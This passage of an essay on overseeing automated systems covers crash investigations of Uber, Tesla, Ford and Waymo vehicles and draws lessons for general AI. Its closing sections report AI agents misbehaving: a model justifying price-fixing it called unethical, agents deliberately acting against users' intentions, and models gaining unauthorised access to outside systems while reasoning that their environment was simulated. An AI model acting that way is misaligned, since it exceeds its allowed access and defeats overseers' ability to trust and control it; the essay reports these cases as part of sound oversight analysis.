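| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The car with history predicted human driving better but drove worse. The collision counts varied too much between runs to prove much alone, but the distance and intervention results also showed worse driving. This complicates the lesson of Tempe, where Uber's software did harm by discarding an object's history. A car needs to know how a pedestrian has been moving, but if it is also given a record of its own movements, it can learn to repeat them.

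De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy based on experiments. Each of the n separate factors in a scene may or may not be a cause of the driver's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible explanations, or 1,024 for ten factors. They trained one network to act under any of these explanations by masking different factors. They then either asked an expert what to do in the situations where the explanations disagreed most, or let the network act under different explanations and compared the rewards. The second method is acceptable in a video game like Pong, but on a public road it would mean letting a car act on explanations that may be wrong.

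Later researchers tried to avoid those experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as a known nuisance and needs only recorded data. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead varied a task's starting state to find out which factors to mask. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause, but they applied it only to two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a jointed arm. This work shows that a low error on recorded driving is poor evidence of safe driving, but it does not show how often commercial driving networks have the problem.

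### Mountain View

An older Tesla crash shows how much easier it is to locate a fault when separate components handle separate jobs. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, engaged. The car steered into the gore area, the paved wedge between two diverging lanes, and hit a crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver.

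GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* gives the sequence from the NTSB's findings. The system lost track of the lane lines and began following lines that led left into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before impact, or roughly 100 metres away, it detected a line on the right with high confidence. It was now tracking the two lines that bordered the gore. Lane centring was working correctly, but it was keeping the car near the middle of a space that was not a lane.

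In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the NTSB attributed the steering to system limitations, specifically that the vision system's processing software could not reliably keep the car in the correct lane. It also named the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot, as part of the probable cause, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

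No collision warning sounded and automatic emergency braking did not activate. The board found that Tesla had not designed these functions to detect a crash attenuator. Adaptive cruise control was also accelerating the car towards its set speed because it detected no vehicle ahead.

Tesla wanted the car to follow the lane, so misreading the lines was a limit of ability. Leaving attenuators out of collision avoidance was a limit of the design, because Tesla expected the driver to handle them. Investigators could tell these limits apart without knowing how Tesla had trained its vision software, and they could see a possible repair for each. Tesla later improved the vision system and made its hands-off-wheel alerts more immediate. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to test collision avoidance on common obstacles such as traffic safety hardware, and NHTSA (2020) quotes this recommendation in its reply.

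### The rolling stop

A written rule can also show that a car's unlawful behaviour was deliberate. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some cars roll through all-way stops. The cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

1. The function was enabled in the FSD settings.
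2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely. Tesla described the function as "designed to" behave this way, so the behavior matched the maker's intent. After the recall, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues" and that the car continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). He also wrote that the car slowed to about 2 mph, but the written limit was nearly three times that speed.

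Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the rolling-stop function. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes involving the function. Regulators objected to a behaviour Tesla had chosen, and Tesla could remove it by switching off a single function. If a network had learned the same habit from human drivers, there would have been no list of conditions to read and probably no switch. It would also have been much harder to tell whether Tesla wanted the behaviour.

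### The investigation into traffic violations

Tesla recalled FSD again in February 2023, on 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) lists faults that included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and failing to stop completely. In its release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla wrote that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Tesla has not said publicly how much hand-written code remains around the network.

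NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025 to examine cars that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The investigation covers about 2.88 million cars. Most reports fell into the groups below, with some overlap.

| Alleged behaviour | Owner complaints | Standing General Order reports | Media reports |
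|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 Standing General Order reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These 80 reports don't give a rate per mile, since NHTSA was still asking Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD engaged. Most are complaints, which may be wrong about what the car did. Because the investigation includes older "Beta" versions, some incidents may predate the single network.

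Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA first extended the deadline to 23 February because Tesla had to review thousands of records by hand (Carrier Management, 2026). A second extension, to 9 March, covered crash data such as video (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and design changes, and limited those answers to "FSD (Supervised)", the name Tesla adopted in 2024. This limit should focus the evidence on the newer software, but it makes comparison with the older software harder.

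NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the preliminary evaluation since then. According to Just Auto, the agency must still complete an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall.

At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop, so it is less likely that the software simply missed the signal. It may have misread the light later, or responded to a light for another lane or to some other cue. In recorded driving, the cars alongside usually start moving when the light turns green, so a network could learn to start when they do. No public evidence shows that this kind of error, called causal confusion, happened here.

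The public crash records rarely help to choose between such explanations. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Model 3 hit a Honda and killed its driver, Stephen Field. Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was engaged, but it redacted three fields of the report, so the public can't tell whether the car was using FSD or basic Autopilot. Tesla designed FSD, but not basic Autopilot, to stop at stop signs. The crash could therefore be a failure of a learned system or the result of a known limit that Tesla relied on the driver to cover.

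Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem with redacted records. Some data may also never reach Tesla. Senator Markey points out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla's figures may undercount the worst crashes.

### Investigating without a rule

Investigators can still find out a good deal about a learned system by running it. In a replay, they feed the recorded camera images back into the same version of the software. This can show, moment by moment, whether the software detected the red light and what path it planned. In its December letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of this kind for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline is to include what the system perceived, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map,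 and what the car planned to do.

A replay can distinguish a misread signal from a bad decision only if the software produces a separate output for the signal. Even then, the network may use different information to draw a traffic light on the driver's screen than it uses to steer, so a correct red light on the screen wouldn't prove that the driving output used it. A replay also stops being accurate once the software chooses a different action from the one recorded, because the recorded images no longer show what the cameras would have seen.

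Counterfactual simulation deals with the second problem by generating new images as the simulated car moves. Engineers can then change the software and see whether the crash still happens. The result depends on how realistic the images are and, usually, on the manufacturer's own simulator.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports Tesla's own analysis of nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had been updating the software that detects when camera visibility is poor. It concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been in place, which is weaker than saying that it would have prevented them. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

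NHTSA upgraded that case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asked for comparisons between software versions, simulations of what the driver's screen would have displayed, and drawings of the car's planned path. These would let the agency check some of Tesla's conclusions itself.

Engineers can learn more about the cause of a failure by testing close variants of the scene. Suppose a car runs a red light while the next lane has a green arrow. Engineers could simulate the approach 200 times with the arrow visible and 200 times with it covered, keeping everything else the same. If the car runs the light 30 times with the arrow visible and never with it covered, the failure rate is 15% with the arrow and, with 95% confidence, less than about 1.5% without it. The arrow is then very probably part of the cause. Engineers can reach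 that conclusion without understanding the network's parameters, and they can use the same test to check whether a repair works.

An intersection in Joppa, Maryland, would have been a good place to try this. Several of the reported incidents happened there, and NHTSA concluded the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since addressed the issue at that intersection, but does not say how. If Tesla changed only its map of Joppa, cars could still make the same mistake at similar intersections. To find out, investigators could run the updated software on copies of the intersection with small changes to the lights and lanes, and then at real intersections with the same layout.

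Such tests establish what triggers a behaviour, but to explain why training produced it, investigators would need to know what the network learned from. None of the eleven requests in NHTSA's December letter specifically mentions training data or the training objective, though the broad requests about design and testing could cover them.

A complaint about Tesla's Robotaxis shows why training data would help investigators. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency was reviewing a petition about roughly 1,000 vehicles. If the claim is true, the network may have copied human drivers who speed past schools, it may have failed to detect the signs, or engineers may have set the speed. Checking how fast drivers in the training data went in school zones would be a good test of the first explanation. Running the software with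 clearer signs would test the second, and asking for the speed settings would test the third.

### Brittle rules and buried faults

The best argument for learned driving is that many of the worst decisions in the earlier cases came from written rules. Uber's engineers, for example, wrote the rule that discarded a pedestrian's history when her label changed. A network trained on human driving doesn't need that rule or have to choose a label before it slows down. If its recordings include thousands of drivers slowing for people in the road, it may respond sensibly to someone pushing a bicycle even if nobody thought of that combination. The Waymo flood and the Cruise dragging suggest that rule writers often fail to anticipate the situations their rules have to cover.

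The argument is plausible for situations that resemble common ones. It is weaker for rare emergencies, because there are few recordings of people handling them well. Few drivers, for example, have had to decide what to do when a pedestrian is trapped under the car.

The main argument against learned driving is that its faults are harder to find and fix. Tesla could switch off the rolling stop without changing how the car drove otherwise. But retraining a network to stop at red lights may also change how it passes cyclists, so engineers have to test everything again. Software engineers use "regression" to mean a new fault in something that used to work. Tesla uses the word frequently in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked the company for its current definition and any earlier ones.

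However, written rules help only if someone reads them in time. Uber kept its history rule until after the Tempe crash, and Waymo's testing did not catch the low damage score for a pole. Written rules also don't guarantee lawful driving. The 2023 recall and the 2025 investigation both included cars going straight from turn-only lanes, so replacing the code does not seem to have introduced that fault, and may not have removed it.

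Learned systems probably handle the ordinary variety of traffic better, while written rules make it much easier to establish what went wrong after a crash. Engineers can combine the two by letting a network propose a path and having a written check reject any path that crosses a stop line on red. Investigators could read that check, and regulators could test it directly. But it would keep the car waiting when a police officer waved it through a red light, unless someone had written an exception.

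## People as the safeguard: safety drivers, hands-free drivers and remote assistants

Engineers often rely on a person to catch an automated car's mistakes, whether they wrote its rules or trained a network. Uber programmed its system to withhold braking for a second because it expected an operator to be watching the road. Ford let its cruise control ignore stopped vehicles at high speed because it expected the driver to be watching. Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, but the software can send a query to a remote assistant when its confidence is low. Each arrangement was safe only if the person responded correctly and in time, and investigators have documented cases where the person did not.

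### The operator in Tempe

Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. NTSB investigators studied footage from a camera inside the car and found that the Tempe operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her own phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. It came on the first lap, on the same section of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later.

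Records from a video service show that the driver's account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no input from her at that point.

The safety driver last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it, so she was looking away for almost exactly the period when the software was mispredicting Elaine Herzberg's path.

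An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, as Uber assumed, but Uber was wrong to rely on one person staying attentive. The street lights were working, and the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the left through lane. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. The real margin was probably about a second longer, because the estimate overstates how early full braking had to begin. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

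### Automation complacency

People tend to monitor reliable machines badly. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when the machine seldom fails, so improving the software can make the person watching it less useful.

The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. That kind of experience can make looking away seem safer than it is. If a car needs its operator to intervene once every 50 hours, and she looks away a third of the time, she will work an average of 150 hours before a failure happens while she is looking away.

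The board called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That description is generous. Complacency usually suggests attention that drifts, but she put the phone in place before the drive began and streamed television, even though Uber banned phones at the wheel and could dismiss people for using them. Still, the car's reliability presumably made this seem safe, since few people would stream a programme while steering an ordinary car through a city at 45 mph. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

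### What Uber could have checked

Uber identified those 18 operators even though it did little monitoring. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. The company could not document how often it checked. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

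A check would have taken very little work. If she also looked down 34% of the time on other trips, ten still images from random moments would have had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.66¹⁰) of including at least one of her looking down. One such image would prove nothing, because operators sometimes had to look at the tablet, but three or four would have been a good reason to watch the video.

About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. Until then, a second operator had sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber gave that task to the person in the driver's seat, with a simpler tablet. The change allowed Uber to run more test cars. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away about a ninth of the time. The real benefit of a second operator was probably smaller, because that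 person also had a screen to attend to. However, having a colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the driver to stream television.

The board nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's oversight only as a contributing factor. One objection is that this obscures Uber's design, which would have put a different operator in the same conditions. Uber built a car that would not brake hard in the emergency and gave no alert until it was too late. The company also switched off Volvo's braking system, removed the second operator and seldom checked on the one who remained.

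The board's findings support much of this objection. It concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency and that the company's safety culture had contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction". In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to the company as well, because it had dropped the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

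The operator knew the rule, had trained for people crossing midblock, and had time to stop, which supports the board's wording. But the board's task is to prevent future crashes, and the design matters more for that than her conduct. The board made six recommendations to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber. They dealt with how companies manage the risks of testing, including inattentive operators.

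When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It had previously allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after no more than four and a half.

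### How Ford's cars judged attention

Ford's cars had a camera on the steering column that monitored the driver whenever BlueCruise was engaged. The NTSB describes its rules:

1. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds without a break, show a warning on the instrument panel, in most cases with a chime.
2. If the driver still does not look at the road, make the warnings more urgent, then slow the car to about 6 mph or stop it.
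3. If the driver looks at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, set the timer back to zero.

Gaze direction is a proxy for attention, and the third rule made that proxy very easy to satisfy. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, then at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel 160 metres during each look at the screen.

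The San Antonio driver followed a similar pattern in the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. Ford's software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance, but together they left him too little time to recognise a stopped car.

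A monitor needs some way to reset, because drivers have to check their mirrors and speed and would soon ignore a monitor that warned them every time. But the reset can require a look at the road longer than a fifth of a second. For its top safety ratings, Euro NCAP requires a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after ten seconds in total within any 30, and the count resets only after a two-second look at the road.

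A stricter timer might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. Ford's software warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, after longer looks away from the road. At the second warning, the car was about 270 metres from the stationary Honda, with ample room to stop. He looked at the road again, but only in short glances between looks at the screen. The warning concerned where he was looking and gave him no information about the Honda. Euro NCAP's rule might have produced earlier or additional warnings, but they would have had the same limitation.

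In Philadelphia, the monitor failed in a different way. It recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact, but an image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a parked Mach-E, asked him to look at several points, and recorded how the software classified his gaze.

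| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone, or the top of the wheel if there was no phone | Instruments | Road ahead | Road ahead |
| The windscreen | Road ahead | Road ahead | Road ahead |
| Just below the windscreen | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments on the right; switching between the two on the left |

In both positions, the software classified a driver looking at a phone as watching the road. The camera estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held up in front of the road is in nearly the same direction. The test used one person in a stationary car, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often drivers exploit it. The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking, and Ford had not designed this monitor to detect impairment.

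The NTSB acknowledged that Ford's camera was still an improvement on monitors that only sense force on the steering wheel. The software followed its rules in both crashes, but Ford can hardly have wanted it to rate these two drivers as attentive, so the monitor's design seems not to have matched Ford's intent. The board asked Ford to add up short distractions over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road. It asked NHTSA to require both in all new cars with partial automation.

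### The school buses in Austin

School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras to film vehicles that pass them illegally, and these cameras recorded Waymo cars doing so from the first week of the school year in August 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports 20 such videos by early December. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) later reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

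One of the Atlanta incidents prompted the federal investigation. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

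Waymo traced the problem to software it first released on 20 August and replaced on 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Every affected car had the new version by 17 November. On 5 December, Waymo said it would file a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it also said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

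The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

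The software repair may have had little to do with this incident. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA concerned cars that moved off too early because of a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses. On 12 January, the car correctly stopped and waited, but it committed a violation after the person serving as a safeguard gave it the wrong answer.

The board has not yet explained the assistant's error. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or been misled by other cars that kept driving past. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars whose drivers could presumably see it directly, so people are not a very dependable standard for this task either.

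### How much weight to give one answer

If the car treats a single "No" as final, its safety at that moment depends entirely on the assistant's error rate. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give one. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the bus was signalling, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is signalling is

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

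By the formula from the Ford cases, if passing a bus that is loading children is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait whenever the probability that the bus is loading children is above about 1%. One "No" leaves that probability at 16%, which is far too high. Even if the car had begun only 50% sure, the probability after one "No" would be 2%. A second, independent "No" would bring the 16% down to about 0.4%, so the car could reasonably go.

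These numbers are invented, and two assistants looking at the same unclear picture would not be independent. But the calculation suggests that a better rule would accept a "Yes" from one assistant, which can safely keep the car where it is, and require confirmation of a "No" that contradicts the car's own evidence. Waiting for confirmation would add little delay, because a school bus usually moves on within a minute or two.

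### Whether the repair worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

That means the repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped. The faulty software had been on the road for about three months before the repair, and roughly nine months of school had passed between the repair and the query. Even if the repair had cut the rate of violations by 60%, there would have been slightly more violations after it than before, because nine months at 40% of the old rate would produce as many as 3.6 months at the full rate. A larger fleet and more people watching for violations would also raise the later total.

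To measure the effect of the repair, regulators need the number of violations and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus, both before and after it. The public can't do this calculation. Even the total number of incidents is hidden in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

St-Pierre reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This could be quite strong evidence of a fix. Austin's buses filmed about 20 violations in about the first 16 weeks of the 2025 school year, and the same rate would have produced at least 25 in the 20 or more school weeks since March. At that rate, the chance of no citations would be negligible if the buses were still filming, Waymo was still driving the same streets at the same hours, and violations still led to citations. If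 so, Waymo had probably solved most of the problem by March, but not with the November update alone, because violations continued in January.

The evidence is best in Austin because of the cameras. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders who happened to see a violation. A city without cameras or observant bystanders could have the same problem and no record of it. Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company that says it has fixed a fault, when two of Waymo's fixes for this one already seem to have failed. He gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's cars break school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do.

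Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told FOX 7 Austin that the company's cars have a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. If so, that is an important benefit, and a reader who commented on Koopman's article argues that it could outweigh some rare lapses. But the figure is little help in judging how the cars behave around school buses. The miles they drove before August are particularly weak evidence, because Waymo says new software introduced the fault that month.

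Waymo could also have avoided the lapses without giving up the benefit. The Austin school district had asked it to pause service only during the hours when school buses were running. Koopman adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online bus-tracking software to keep away from the buses. Any of these would have protected children while Waymo found out whether its repair worked.

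### When a person can be a safeguard

People need more time to respond than designers may assume. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car alerted the operator that its software was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. Even with full braking from 45 mph, the car needed the distance it would cover at that speed in a little over a second to stop. If she had responded equally quickly to a warning about Herzberg, it would have had to come at least four seconds before impact to be useful. Uber's software didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and when software detects a hazard that late, the car has to brake for itself.

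The person also needs an alert, but software can only give one for a problem it has detected. Waymo's car could request help because its software had detected its own uncertainty. There is no sign that Ford's software had detected the stopped car in San Antonio, so it could only warn the driver about where he was looking. For hazards the software misses, the only protection is a person watching the road constantly, which people do badly. Better driver monitoring can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

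An alert is of little use to a remote assistant without the right information. To decide whether a bus is signalling, the assistant needs a clear view of its stop arms and lights, and needs it for long enough to see the lights flash, since a single image might catch them between flashes. The assistant also needs to be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should then stay where it is. The NTSB has not said what the assistant in Michigan could see or which answers were available.

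Finally, the company has to measure how often the person succeeds. For remote assistants this should be fairly easy. Waymo could mix school bus recordings, for which it already knows the right answers, into the assistants' normal work. If they answered 300 in a row correctly, the company could say with 95% confidence that their error rate on such scenes was below about 1%. The recordings would have to include difficult cases, because assistants who answer 99% of all questions correctly may do much worse on the few that the car's software handles worst, where it needs their help.

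Safety drivers and ordinary drivers are harder to test, because people pay more attention when they know someone is testing them. Operators' success on Uber's closed training track could not show how they would behave on their seventy-third trip along the same road. Recordings from normal trips, which Uber already had the cameras to make, are better evidence because they show how long people look away. A company can compare that with the time its software leaves them to respond.

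## What the cases imply for overseeing more general AI systems

Companies now give language models work that involves writing software, using websites and running other programs for hours at a time. They rely on much the same protections as carmakers do, including tests before release, written rules and people who can step in. The crash cases suggest an argument for why these protections may not be enough:

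1. Automated cars caused harm while working as their makers had trained or designed them to.
2. The gap between design and intention often lay in a situation that the makers could have foreseen.
3. More general systems face more kinds of situation, and it is harder to specify what they are for.
4. Checking a system against its specification, or counting on a person to intervene, misses such gaps.
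5. So oversight needs tests that start from hazards, safeguards that work independently of the system, records of what the system perceived and decided, and investigators from outside the company.

### A selected sample

The NTSB and NHTSA tend to investigate crashes that look alarming, so these cases are a poor guide to how often automated cars go wrong. Waymo's overall record is good. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Two studies compared part of that mileage with human driving.

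| Miles studied | Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |

Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than even recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also cites a later study by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

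Waymo's researchers wrote the crash-rate studies, but the insurance claims show a similar pattern, and the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. There is much less evidence on deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so we would expect two or three deaths in 200 million miles of average driving. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, we could say with 95% confidence only that their rate was below 3 ÷ 200 million, or 1.5 per 100 million miles.

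The first premise says only that this kind of failure happens, and a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall while being worse than them in one situation. Suppose that situation accounts for one in 1,000 of the injury crashes that human drivers have. If the automated cars are ten times worse there and 80% better everywhere else, their injury crashes as a share of the human total are

0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21

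The overall reduction falls from 80% to 79%, and nobody would spot the problem from crash rates.

Waymo's record matters more for deciding what to do about such failures. Keeping its cars off the road until engineers had closed every gap would probably lead to more injuries than it prevented, whereas pausing service while school buses are running would sacrifice very little. Makers of partial automation can't use the same defence so easily. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. General AI systems have no agreed human baseline for comparison.

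### Hand-written rules and foresight

Many of the best-documented faults were in rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as Uber's one-second pause, Ford's cut-off for stationary vehicles and Cruise's rule for pulling over after a side impact. These were largely ordinary engineering mistakes, which tell us little about systems that learn from data. None of the public crash records includes a training objective, and the clearest examples of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal come from video games and simulators.

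A weaker version of the argument still holds. Uber's engineers misjudged the effect of their own rule even though they could read it. The makers of a large neural network have no such rule to read, so they have one less way to catch a mistake. General AI systems also have hand-written parts, including their instructions, their permissions and the thresholds in the software that monitors them.

The second premise is supported by good evidence from before several of the failures, which matters because almost any situation looks foreseeable once it has hurt someone. Uber taught its operators to look out for people crossing midblock, Ford knew that its cruise control would not respond to some stopped cars, and traffic law already set out what Waymo's cars had to do behind a school bus. The evidence is weaker for Cruise. Another car throwing a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path is a freak event,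 although someone lying under a car after a collision is not hard to imagine.

Uber and Ford had foreseen the hazard and relied on a person to handle it. The second premise doesn't quite fit those two companies, because they misjudged the safeguard.

### What a general system is for

A robotaxi company can choose the streets its cars use, but a company that sells a general language model has much less control over what its customers ask for. The number of possible situations also grows faster than the number of conditions that matter. Waymo's car hit the utility pole only because four conditions held at once. There are about 230,000 ways to choose four conditions from 50, and about 2.6 billion from 500. Nobody can check that many combinations one by one, although most are harmless and a system that has learned something general doesn't need a separate test for each.

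Harm is also easier to recognise in driving. A collision leaves damage and usually a witness, whereas a language model's failure may be an invented result on page 40 of a document. This limits how much of the crash investigators' method will transfer to general AI, but it also supports the third premise, because a purpose is harder to specify when failures to meet it are hard to see.

Language models have a large advantage over driving software because they can often state what their designers want. Cruise's software could not work out that its rule for pulling over made no sense with a person under the car, but almost any current language model would say, if asked, that the car should stay still. If models reliably acted on what they can state, their makers would not need to anticipate every situation, and the third premise would be much weaker.

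General AI systems do not always act on what they know. Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models justified taking part in price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions, not only by writing answers) from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's risk report (2026) rates incidents partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user had intended. A clearer specification would not have helped in such cases if the agent already had the information it needed.

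### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by an outside partner, left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic was investigating its own product, much as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash with new software, so its conclusions warrant similar caution.

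In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents, in July, it took such statements largely at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had instead concluded that the models, in their reasoning, favoured whichever interpretation of the evidence let them continue, and that it should not have used what a model wrote to make strong claims about what the model believed.

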